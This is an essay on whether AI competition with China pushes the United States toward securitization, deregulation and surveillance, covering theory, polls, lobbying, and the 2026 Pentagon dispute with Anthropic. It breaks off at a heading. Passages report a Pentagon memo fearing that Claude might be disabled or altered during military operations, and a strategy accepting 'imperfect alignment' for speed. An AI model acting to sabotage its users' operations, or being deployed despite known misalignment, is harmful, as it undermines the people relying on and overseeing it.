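# Does AI competition with China push democracies toward securitization and surveillance?

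## What securitization means and how AI became a contest with China

In international relations, securitization is the process by which people come to accept an issue as a threat to survival that justifies measures outside normal politics. Since about 2017, American officials, military advisers and technology executives have described AI development as a race between the United States and China that one side will win. Critics argue that this framing lets national-security reasoning weaken civil liberties, regulation and open science at home. Defenders of competition answer that a democracy can race and stay free, and that losing to an authoritarian state would reduce liberty far more than anything Washington is likely to do to its own citizens.

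Both sides tend to conflate three claims: that officials talk about AI as a security threat, that this talk changes policy, and that rivalry with China is the cause. A speech about China is good evidence that officials talk this way, but it does not show that a law changed or that China was the reason.

### The parts of a securitizing move

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out securitization theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). They argue that calling something a security matter is itself a political act. An actor with some standing tells an audience that a threat endangers the survival of something the audience values (the "referent object") and that only exceptional measures, such as secrecy, waived review or emergency powers, will save it. This claim is a "securitizing move", and it becomes securitization only if the audience accepts it.

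A newspaper advertisement from January 2025 contains most of these parts. The day after attending Donald Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI company Scale AI, addressed him in a full-page advertisement in *The Washington Post*: "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War." *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Transformer's critical history of the framing from spring 2026, quotes the advertisement. The actor is Wang, whose company had won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. The thing to be protected is America. The threat is defeat by China, which a letter linked from the advertisement named as the rival. The word "war" implies a need for exceptional measures, since governments at war suspend ordinary rules. The audience is Trump and, less directly, the newspaper's readers.

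Readers can't tell from the text alone whether the securitizing move worked. Also, not everything people demand in the name of a war is exceptional. A bigger research budget that Congress passes in the usual way is ordinary politics, even if it is presented in the language of war.

The theory also leaves open whether the danger is real. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) stresses that an issue is securitized when its portrayal as a threat persuades people, whether or not the state's survival is truly at stake. Evidence that the race framing persuaded Washington therefore does not show that China is harmless. Even if China is dangerous, any particular measure still has to be justified.

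Later scholars split the concept into threat-based and risk-based securitization. Threat-based securitization points to an adversary and an imminent harm, and it justifies secrecy and unconstrained action. Risk-based securitization concerns conditions that might lead to harm, often with no enemy in view, and it justifies precautions such as safety margins and monitoring. In normal politics, people weigh a goal against other goods. A government that treats AI as a risk may end up with more regulation, while one that treats it as a weapon in a rival's hands may decide it can do without regulation. But Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells warn that risk language can make insecurity feel permanent and encourage people to police themselves.

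The referent object can vary too. A 2023 statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, begins, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority," and asks governments to protect humanity. Theorists call this macrosecuritization. It can conflict with national securitization, since states that fear losing to each other have reason to take less care and to distrust agreements. But the two sometimes coincide. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells give the example of a government that forces AI companies to guard their models against Chinese theft, which also keeps them from terrorists.

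### How the race framing took hold

Senator Ted Cruz was describing AI as a race with China by the autumn of 2016, according to ArcaMax, a news syndicator. Wider alarm followed in 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. That November, Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Alphabet, Google's parent company, told a security conference in Washington that China would catch up by 2020 and dominate the industry by 2030.

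Companies soon began using the argument. In 2018, after a scandal over the misuse of users' data, Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook told the Senate that restricting American innovation in areas such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. This was an early use of the race framing directly against a privacy rule.

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in the same year, with Schmidt as its chair. In its 2021 report, the Commission wrote that "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans." It called for a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter export controls on chip-making equipment, and also made proposals on civil liberties. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them.

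The chip controls came before the release of ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, so the contest was already under way when the chatbot changed what officials thought was at stake. According to Transformer, senior people in the Biden administration grew concerned about artificial general intelligence, a system that would match human beings across most intellectual work, and the idea spread in Washington that whoever built it first would hold a lasting advantage. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote the best-known statement of that view in a 2024 essay. In January 2025, after background talks with Biden's senior staff, Axios reported that the administration had planned each of its steps to stop China from building such a system first.

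On January 20, 2025, Trump revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which had required developers of the largest models to report on their training and testing. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model the same day. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said R1 showed that Trump was right to revoke the order, because it had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same." But R1 is very unlikely to have caused the revocation, since Republicans had promised it in their 2024 platform. Sacks was using the rivalry with China to justify a decision that had already been made.

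The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens by claiming that the country is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. It calls for removing regulatory barriers, discouraging state AI laws and buying more AI for the government, especially the Pentagon. Official language remained similar in 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard," at about the time *The Wall Street Journal* reported that he would lead possible talks on AI with Beijing. By October some heads of AI companies were asking for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, and Trump resisted, arguing that China would gain, as the Associated Press reported in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

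The race framing has supported opposite policies, which makes it hard to treat as the cause of any one of them. Biden's officials invoked the race to keep American chips out of China. David Sacks invoked it to argue that it was better for Chinese AI systems to run on American chips than on Chinese ones. Biden's order added duties for developers while his staff talked constantly of China, and Trump's plan removes duties. "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done," Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, told Transformer. If she is right, the framing can justify almost any policy, and how it is used depends on who is in office and who is lobbying them.

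Transformer has a stake in this history because its main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funded two of the research groups that the article credits with shaping Biden's policy. The article discloses this connection. It also argues that the premise of the race is largely wrong, since China's main AI strategy focuses on spreading applications through the economy and never mentions general intelligence. That is a fair point about government plans, though several Chinese companies say they are pursuing general intelligence.

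### What official texts emphasize

Two studies have tried to quantify this language. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells collected 25 American texts from government bodies, technical and scientific organizations and the press, and tagged passages with 30 labels, such as "risk", "adversary" and "regulation". They drew the first labels from securitization theory and added others after a round of reading. They then calculated each label's share of all the tags in each document.

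The paper's sharpest contrast is between the Commission's report (listed in the bibliography as the interim version of November 2019) and Biden's 2023 order. "Militarization" made up 10.67% of codings in the report and 1.60% in the order, while "regulation" made up 3.34% in the report and 20.32% in the order. "Risk" accounted for 42.24% of the order's codings. The report also contained 696 references to China.

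These percentages can't support strong conclusions, because the researchers chose the 25 texts by hand and the contrast rests on two of them. Some of the gap comes from the different purposes of those two texts, since Congress had asked the Commission to write about national security, while an executive order exists to instruct agencies. The study does establish that different parts of the American government describe AI differently. Defence and security bodies mostly wrote about adversaries, civilian departments mostly wrote about risks, and two of the texts did not treat AI as a security matter at all. The researchers also suspected a difference between the first Trump administration and Biden's, but found too few documents to settle the question.

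Word counts also do not measure effects. Biden's order uses the mild language of risk management, but it based its reporting requirement for AI developers on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 for the Korean War. This legal basis puts the order closer to the exceptional measures described in securitization theory than its wording suggests. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, however, regard such reporting as normal politics because aviation and pharmaceutical companies follow similar rules.

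A different method finds China even less prominent. In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) mapped which terms occur within fifteen words of each other in official texts from 2023 to 2025, and scored each term by how many others it connects to. In the American texts, "risk" scored highest at 0.388, meaning it was linked to 19 of the 49 other terms in the network. "Right" scored 0.367 and "privacy" 0.347. China was not among the leading terms.

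This counts against the idea that rivalry pervades all of American AI policy, but the evidence is weaker than it seems. The American corpus is small ("risk" occurs only 152 times in it), Biden's order is the only American text the paper names, and a set of documents on the rights of people subject to automated decisions will naturally be about rights. Guo and Zhang add that policy texts record an ideal of governance, which may differ from how it is enforced. The two studies agree on Biden's order, where they overlap.

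### Whether the public accepts the move

Securitization needs an audience, and opinion polls offer a rough test of one, the American public. The answers depend heavily on whether the question mentions the trade-offs of winning.

Most Americans support US leadership in AI when survey questions don't mention tradeoffs. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72% of 2,000 Americans surveyed in spring 2025 rated the importance of US leadership at 6 or higher on a scale from 0 to 10, including 37% who chose 10. The *National Tracking Poll* (2025) from TechNet, an industry group, found 69% of voters concerned that other countries were moving faster, in a question that mentioned a potential threat to America's "long-term global security". Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found more limited enthusiasm.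 In June 2026, 43% of adults called American leadership extremely or very important, including 54% of Republicans, 34% of Democrats and 26% of adults under 30. Complacency does not explain these lukewarm answers, since three times as many people thought China was ahead as thought the United States was.

Most Americans want the United States to lead in AI, but most also want to keep safety rules even if they slow development. Gallup surveyed them in 2025 for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that Schmidt founded after the Commission closed and an unlikely source of bias against the race framing. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80% of respondents, including 79% of Republicans, wanted the government to keep safety and data-security rules for AI "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly." Only 9% preferred to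 develop AI as quickly as possible "even if it means reducing rules", and 11% were unsure. In the same survey, 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries.

That question did not name China, but one in a December 2025 Fox News poll did. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that 8 in 10 registered voters favored a careful approach that would manage potential risks to the country, while 2 in 10 favored rapid advancement "to stay ahead of countries like China." The word "careful" is easy to agree with, which may have raised support for that option. The share favoring speed was larger than for the earlier question, which might be because this one mentioned China, but the samples and wording differ too much to say.

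In March 2025, 62% of voters told the firm Change Research that they wanted "strict rules to make AI safe and fair, even if it slows innovation," while 20% wanted fewer rules, according to *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation*. In April 2026 the firm asked 2,702 voters about stricter rules that might give China the lead in AI. Swartz reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that a majority still chose the rules, though he gives no percentage, and that more Republicans favoured regulation on those terms than opposed it.

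*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports the most recent poll, for which the AP-NORC Center interviewed 2,140 adults in late September 2026. In that poll, 64% said AI was developing too fast, including 54% of Republicans. About 8 in 10 called it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control. Slightly under half said the same of competing with China, according to Fortune. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) found the same month that 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. If Americans have accepted AI as an existential threat, they seem to see it more as a threat to humanity than to their country's place in a race.

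Security language can even raise support for oversight. In a May 2026 survey of Republican voters for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026), 85% supported independent audits to check that advanced AI systems pose no major national security risk. On military uses, though, a rival's conduct does seem to affect public opinion. Gallup found in 2025 that support for AI-enabled weapons depends on other nations developing them first.

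None of these questions covers the tradeoff that most worries civil libertarians, between competing with China and protecting privacy from surveillance. Gallup's phrase "data security" comes closest, but it could as easily mean protection from Chinese hackers as from the American government. On safety rules, at least, most Americans accept that there is a contest but reject the exceptional step that is supposed to follow from it. The general public may not be the audience that counts, however. The Commerce Department imposed the October 2022 chip controls by rule, without needing a vote.

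## The critics' argument and the reply that the trade-off is false

Critics of the race framing start with companies, which can lobby officials directly. The AI Now Institute, an American research group that campaigns against concentrated power in the technology industry, argues that companies use the contest with China to resist regulation and win state support. Defenders of competition reply that the contest is real regardless of who profits from it.

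### Who gains from the race argument

The AI Now Institute's *US-China AI Race* (2023) documents the argument's use in several disputes over antitrust and privacy. The notes Mark Zuckerberg took to his 2018 Senate hearing, which a photographer captured, included the line "break up strengthens Chinese companies." In 2021, when House members proposed to restrict mergers by the largest platforms and make them share data with competitors, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook published a paper warning of the bills' dangers to national security. Twelve former senior defence officials sent a similar letter, and Politico later found that all twelve had ties to organizations funded by or linked to big technology companies. The US Chamber of Commerce also cited competition with China in opposing a federal privacy bill.

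AI Now answers that Beijing was itself tightening antitrust enforcement against Alibaba and Tencent at the time, and that China has a growing body of data-protection law. China's rules may not protect people from the Chinese state, but they undercut the claim that Chinese companies face no restrictions.

By 2025 companies were citing the race with China to ask for government help as well as to resist regulation. AI Now Institute's *AI's False Gods* (2025) lists subsidies, public investment and export controls among the results, and notes that OpenAI had called the freedom to train on copyrighted work a security matter. Export controls don't fit the critics' theory well, though, because they closed off a large market for Nvidia and Oracle, which were deeply unhappy about them. Some officials were evidently acting on the race framing against the wishes of powerful companies.

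An argument can be correct even if it benefits the people making it, and AI Now's evidence is mostly about what lobbyists said. None of those antitrust and privacy bills became law, but Congress rejects technology bills for many reasons. Worries about jobs and investment can defeat a regulation even when competition with China isn't a factor. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models, after eight Democratic members of Congress objected that it could hurt "the innovation economy of California."

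### Whether rules would hand victory to China

The attempts to block state AI laws are a better test, because their supporters invoked China openly. In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that state rules could "undermine" national security, and Google asked for federal law to override them. That May the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI, which supporters defended as necessary to avoid losing to China. The argument failed in the Senate, which removed the moratorium in July by 99 votes to 1. Trump, who already favoured deregulation, accepted it. His executive order of December 2025 told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened some states' broadband funding. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the laws stand unless a court or Congress removes them.

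The argument also delayed a federal measure. In May 2026, Trump cancelled the signing of an order on testing powerful models for cybersecurity risks, hours before the ceremony. He said that "we're leading China" and that he did not want to get in the way of that lead. Sheehan (2026), in *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, reports that Trump signed a reduced version two weeks later. It lets companies volunteer a new model for government testing thirty days before release, rather than the ninety in the earlier draft. If Trump's stated reason was his real one, this is about as close as the public record comes to showing that the argument changed a policy.

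In May 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the Senate that a danger of regulation was slowing American industry so that "China or somebody else makes faster progress." Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and her co-authors Xiao and Ding replied in *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* (2023) that Chinese language models were two or three years behind and relied on American research and chips, and that Chinese developers already worked under much stricter rules. A Chinese chief executive joked to Xiao that his country's models were not allowed to count to ten, because eight and nine recall the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989. One draft rule would have made developers verify the truth of their training data.

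The first half of that reply is out of date, since the gap is now a matter of months. But China closed most of the gap while its rules were in force, which strengthens the second half. Since 2023, companies there have had to register models for public use and test them on thousands of sensitive questions, and the models must answer at least 90% of the questions "correctly". Some companies waited months for approval, and others gave up on generative AI. Sheehan attributes China's progress largely to researchers, capital and engineering capacity, not to the rules. He thinks those factors matter far more than regulation, and that American companies have since regained some of their lead through their advantage in capital and computing power.

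Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, critiques the argument more systematically in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). He calls it the "Regulation Sacrifice", the idea of giving up oversight now, winning the race, and restoring the rules later from a position of strength. He argues that this makes sense only if the lead lasts, rules slow innovation enough to matter, and arriving first adds more security than hasty deployment takes away.

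Abiri argues that leads do not last, citing a ranking based on users' preferences between chatbots. The best American model's lead over the best Chinese one in that ranking fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the lead at 2.7% in March 2026 and called the gap "effectively closed" (Business Today, 2026). In October, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that one independent index scored the Chinese company Moonshot's new model at 55, behind only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58.

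A small difference in scores can correspond to a lag of months. Epoch AI, a research group, finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. A US government evaluation, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, put that model about eight months behind the frontier in April 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka 2026) gives the most recent figure, which is shorter. On December 3, 93 days had passed since a publicly available proprietary model first matched the score of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download). Companies may have stronger models they have not released, so the true gap could be larger or smaller.

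The gap between Chinese and American models also depends on the skill. In July 2026, British and American government testers scored an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K3, at 32.2% for cyberattack ability, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

Abiri is right that nobody has built an unassailable lead, and "win first, tidy up later" offers no obvious moment at which to tidy up. But the American lead, though short, has persisted, and by Epoch AI's measure every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. Someone who defends competition only as a way to stay a few months ahead indefinitely can accept these numbers. Past gaps also can't confirm or rule out the belief, which Transformer traces through Biden's White House, that AI will speed up its own development so sharply that a few months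 become decisive.

Abiri's evidence that good rules impose little burden is weaker. He points to a British scheme in which financial firms test products under a regulator's supervision. Authorization took 40% less time than usual, and firms that completed testing attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers, but the regulator chooses who takes part and may have picked better firms. He also notes that median American drug review times fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after reforms that began in 1992. That shows that a well-run review is faster than a badly run one, but it doesn't show how much a new review would delay a company that currently faces none. One survey he presents as early evidence about AI regulation asked investors about digital assets. Abiri accepts that bad rules do harm, and cites the Dodd-Frank banking law, which raised the sector's costs by more than $50 billion a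 year.

The short lead also makes delay matter more to anyone who wants to stay ahead. Baidu's chatbot, ERNIE Bot, waited roughly six months for its Chinese security assessment. A delay that long would exceed the 93-day lead. Thirty days of voluntary testing would use up much less of it, especially since a company can keep training its next model in the meantime. So some rules involve a real trade-off and others almost none, and a general appeal to competition with China doesn't help a legislator tell them apart.

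On security, Abiri argues that rivals soon get the same dangerous capabilities, while the checks that would have limited the damage are gone. He has in mind cyberattacks and disinformation first, then help with biological weapons, and eventually systems that nobody controls. He takes this sequence from 2023 Senate testimony by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who drew a different lesson and warned that pausing American development would hand power to "adversaries who do not share our values." A head start of a few months can matter in cybersecurity, where whoever finds a flaw first can fix it or exploit it. But defenders benefit only if somebody tests the model and warns them before its release, and the race argument was used to delay that sort of oversight.

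### Whether race talk creates the race

Some of the researchers most worried about advanced AI think the race framing is dangerous even where it changes no law. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, and his colleague Stephen Cave argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that race rhetoric breeds distrust and makes cooperation harder, whether or not a race exists. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that there is little sign of a Chinese state project to reach superintelligence first, and that Americans who act as though there were one may provoke it.

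The mechanism starts when Washington announces a race for dominance and restricts chip exports. Beijing concludes that the United States means to hold it back and spends more on independence, and Washington treats the spending as proof that China was racing all along. Abiri collects Chinese statements that show parts of this mechanism. At the UN Security Council in 2023, China's ambassador accused "a certain developed country" of seeking technological hegemony. In April 2025, Xi Jinping urged officials to master high-end chips and basic software.

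However, China's national AI plan dates from 2017, and Xi was already telling officials to take "the high ground" in core AI technologies in October 2018, four years before the broad chip controls. American talk did not create Chinese ambition, but it may have made China more determined to do without American suppliers. This narrower claim is more plausible, though Chinese deliberations are opaque and the evidence for it is limited to public speeches and the timing of policies.

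Safety scholars add that belief in a race can be enough to make developers careless. Han and colleagues model the problem in a paper that Abiri cites. In their model, precautions have a cost, and developers who skip them move faster. If most of the reward goes to whoever finishes first, each developer has a reason to skip the precautions, even when all of them would prefer that everyone take them. Persuading developers that the prize is enormous and the rival close strengthens that incentive. The same model supports regulation, though, since a rule that binds every competitor removes the advantage of skipping precautions. American law can bind American companies but not Chinese ones, which is why defenders of competition doubt that softer language in Washington would achieve much on its own.

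The critics disagree about who is to blame. AI Now holds that people who warn of extinction from AI have encouraged the race by portraying the technology as all-powerful, and so as something China must never have. This criticism applies to some of the same community that now warns against racing.

### How defenders propose to compete and stay free

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence is often cited as a source of the race framing, but its 2021 report also devoted a chapter to privacy, civil liberties and civil rights. The Commission recommended that intelligence agencies, the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI assess the risks AI systems pose to those rights and have sensitive systems tested independently. It also called for more public disclosure, better ways for people to contest decisions influenced by AI, and a stronger Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight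 Board, the independent body that reviews counterterrorism programmes. It described the concentration of the AI industry as a threat to American competitiveness, a view that large technology companies were unlikely to welcome.

Its privately funded successor, the Special Competitive Studies Project, has the same leaders and puts more weight on flexibility. In 2023, the Project and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory published a framework to help regulators identify and focus on the uses of AI with the greatest potential for harm or benefit. AI Now complains that the Project has also promoted "non-regulatory approaches to governance" without explaining how they would work. The Commission's proposals are more specific about government surveillance than the Project's, but they are weak because they depend on agencies to assess themselves and on watchdogs that a later administration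 can underfund or ignore.

Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that military spending on AI was too small to count as an arms race. Scholars reserve that term for rivals who build up weapons at abnormal speed in response to each other. Scharre still feared that competition would push armed forces to deploy unsafe systems. In his book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), he describes China's surveillance state as a model that other governments may adopt, and urges democracies to offer a better one. On this view, protecting privacy at home is part of competing. Critics can fairly reply that the United States is a poor example, since it has no general federal privacy law.

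In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote that democracies should use AI for defence in all ways "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries." He treats mass domestic surveillance and mass propaganda as clear violations of this rule, and fully autonomous weapons as a harder case because they have legitimate defensive uses. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon arose from limits of this kind. The rule is stricter than most proposals from defenders of competition, but it judges a democracy by comparison with its enemies, and a government can harm its citizens a good deal while remaining much freer than China. The rule also doesn't specify who decides when a use violates it.

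OpenAI's version is "democratic AI". In its March 2025 submission to the White House, it asked for policies to ensure that American-led AI prevails over "CCP-built autocratic, authoritarian AI." It later defined the term to include people's freedom to decide how they use AI, free markets, and preventing governments from using AI to amass control. Amodei's rule would forbid American agencies from doing certain things, while OpenAI's phrase mostly describes whose systems should win. The company's first partner in a programme to spread democratic AI abroad was the United Arab Emirates, a monarchy without competitive national elections. OpenAI might say that the Emirates would otherwise buy from China, but that argument is about influence and has little to do with democracy.

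Alex Karp, the head of the data-analysis company Palantir, thinks the problem is the technology industry's reluctance to serve the state. In *The Technological Republic* (2025), he and Nicholas Zamiska argue that engineers owe a debt to the country that made their success possible and have a duty to help defend it. Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons company Anduril, and his colleague Trae Stephens made a similar case in *The Washington Post* in 2018, after Google employees protested against military work. They argued that technology companies that want peace should stand with the American defence community, because shunning it helps less scrupulous powers. Palantir and Anduril both sell to the government, but the harder problem with the argument is that a duty to help the state doesn't settle what engineers should do when the state asks for something wrong. Karp told investors in early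 2025 that Palantir was there to "scare our enemies and, on occasion, kill them," and AI Now connects his tone with the administration's plans for mass deportations and more police surveillance, which are aimed at people inside the country.

Much of this reasoning relies on China's authoritarianism to show that it is a military danger. How a government treats its own citizens does not settle how it will treat other countries, and democracies have started wars too. Defenders of competition have better evidence in China's conduct, such as its military pressure on Taiwan, though that evidence supports only particular measures. The risk of an invasion of Taiwan is a reason to build drones and missiles but a poor reason to collect Americans' phone records.

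### The data advantage

The claim that China gains an edge from freer use of personal data links competition to surveillance most directly. If it were true, privacy law would put democracies at a strategic disadvantage. Kai-Fu Lee, a venture capitalist and former head of Google China, has suggested that Chinese users are more willing to trade privacy for convenience. AI Now replies that Chinese consumers and workers have objected to facial recognition in public spaces and housing estates, and that Chinese law does limit what companies may do with data.

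Bruce Schneier, an American security expert, and the computer scientist James Waldo argued in *AI Can Thrive in Open Societies* (2019) that the premise rests on a misunderstanding of how AI research works. They said that more data does not automatically produce better systems, that much progress comes from new methods that need less data, and that open societies are good at producing such methods. Events since then have mostly supported them. China's language-model developers have been short of advanced chips, and nothing suggests that access to citizens' payment records or camera footage has put them ahead in general-purpose AI.

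Surveillance data does help a country build some products, such as facial recognition. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (2023), by the economists Martin Beraja, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, found that Chinese facial recognition firms whose police contracts gave them access to more surveillance data went on to produce more commercial software. The products that such data helps build are largely for surveillance, so a democracy that declined to compete in them would lose little beyond some sales.

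Critics still suspect that American officials have been tempted by China's approach. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American privacy group, used freedom-of-information law to obtain a presentation on China's technology sector prepared for the National Security Commission in May 2019. Naomi Klein quoted it in The Intercept a year later. One slide called mass surveillance "a killer application for deep learning," and others listed the Chinese government's support for facial recognition among the country's advantages. The slides presented surveillance to the Commission as a driver of the industry, with little sign of alarm. But they describe China and do not recommend that the United States copy it. The Commission's final report condemned Chinese surveillance and proposed the safeguards described above, so the presentation is better evidence of how people in the field talked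 in 2019 than of what the Commission wanted.

Two factual disputes remain. Critics say rivalry with China has expanded surveillance in democracies and weakened the bodies that oversee it, while defenders say the expansion has other causes or that the safeguards still work. The two sides also disagree about whether the rivalry is closing off research that scientists used to share.

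## Surveillance and oversight in the United States and Europe

The critics' best American example is the Pentagon's AI strategy, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued on January 9, 2026 (Department of War, 2026). Hegseth describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins" and argues that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not reliably do what people intend. He tells staff to approach risk tradeoffs "as if we were at war" and creates a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by statute. Such waivers would count as exceptional measures under securitization theory, though the board can't override Congress.

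The strategy also gives officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Such a clause lets the military use a model for anything the law permits, even if the maker's usage policy forbids it. Most of the strategy concerns weapons, planning and office work, so this clause is its main link to domestic surveillance. The clause also brought the Pentagon into conflict with Anthropic. Defence and intelligence agencies had used the company's model, Claude, since 2024.

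### The dispute with Anthropic

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts the negotiations between the Pentagon and Anthropic in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. It considered Claude too unreliable for such weapons, and its CEO, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address. The two restrictions were only written terms, since Anthropic couldn't see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of stopping prohibited uses.

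On February 24, 2026, Hegseth told Amodei that his concerns were "understandable" but that other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses. The company refused, despite his threat to declare it a supply-chain risk or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel its services as essential to national security.

The Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The dispute was therefore about who sets the limits. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, defends the government's position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He argues that a company may criticize the government or decline its business, but that a vendor that reserves control over lawful military uses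 creates uncertainty in operations. The objection is reasonable, since Amodei is not an elected official, but it supports choosing another supplier more clearly than punishing Anthropic.

On February 27 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, including work unrelated to defence. Hours later OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. OpenAI accepted use for all lawful purposes, but said the contract also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons. In a memo to his staff that The Information published, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". OpenAI soon announced additional wording against deliberately monitoring Americans, including with purchased data. If the Pentagon accepted those terms, it probably objected less to the content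 of Anthropic's limits than to how firmly a company could hold the government to them.

Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the talks, justified it in a four-page memo. He warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. He said the risk had risen because of the company's insistence on limits beyond the law and its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". He also said that Anthropic wanted a role in approving operations. As evidence, he cited a December meeting at which, by his account, the company said the military would have to call it for permission to make an exception to one of the limits.

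### Why two courts disagreed

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two procurement laws. In California, Lin ruled for the company on nearly all its claims on August 27. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against protected speech, and the Fifth Amendment by denying Anthropic the required chance to respond. The procurement law in her case, which Congress passed in 2010, concerns the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system. By the time she ruled, the government no longer disputed that Anthropic could not access a model once the military had installed it. The Pentagon had also skipped required steps, and its record did not show that it had considered a milder measure.

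The government's behaviour made its fear hard to believe. On March 4, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Officials later discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, its cybersecurity model. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose its suppliers, but wrote that national security was "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics."

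The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., reached the opposite result on September 25 under a 2018 law on supply-chain security. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote for the majority that there was "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that continued use of Claude posed a risk the law covers. Katsas concluded that Hegseth, as secretary, was responsible for weighing the dangers of a new technology and had violated neither the statute nor the Constitution. Judge Neomi Rao joined him, and Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

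The same court had already shown wartime deference in April, when it refused to suspend the designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing military procurement "during an active military conflict" with Iran.

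On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. The court had not decided on the request by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, predicted that it would grant it, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings for the executive. For now, the designation under the 2018 law stands.

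The framing of AI as a race with China plausibly helped produce the "any lawful use" rule, which comes from a strategy built around speed, but Hegseth placed the rule in a passage attacking "utopian idealism" and diversity programmes. The punishment of Anthropic has a more domestic explanation. Neither Trump's post nor Hegseth's mentions China, and both attack Anthropic's politics and its attempt to dictate terms to the military. A government concerned only with beating China would also have had reason to keep one of the best American models. Some people who favour competing hard with China sided with Anthropic in the appeals court, including Saif Khan, who worked on chip controls under Biden, and Michael Sobolik, a China hawk at the Hudson Institute.

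### What "lawful" permits

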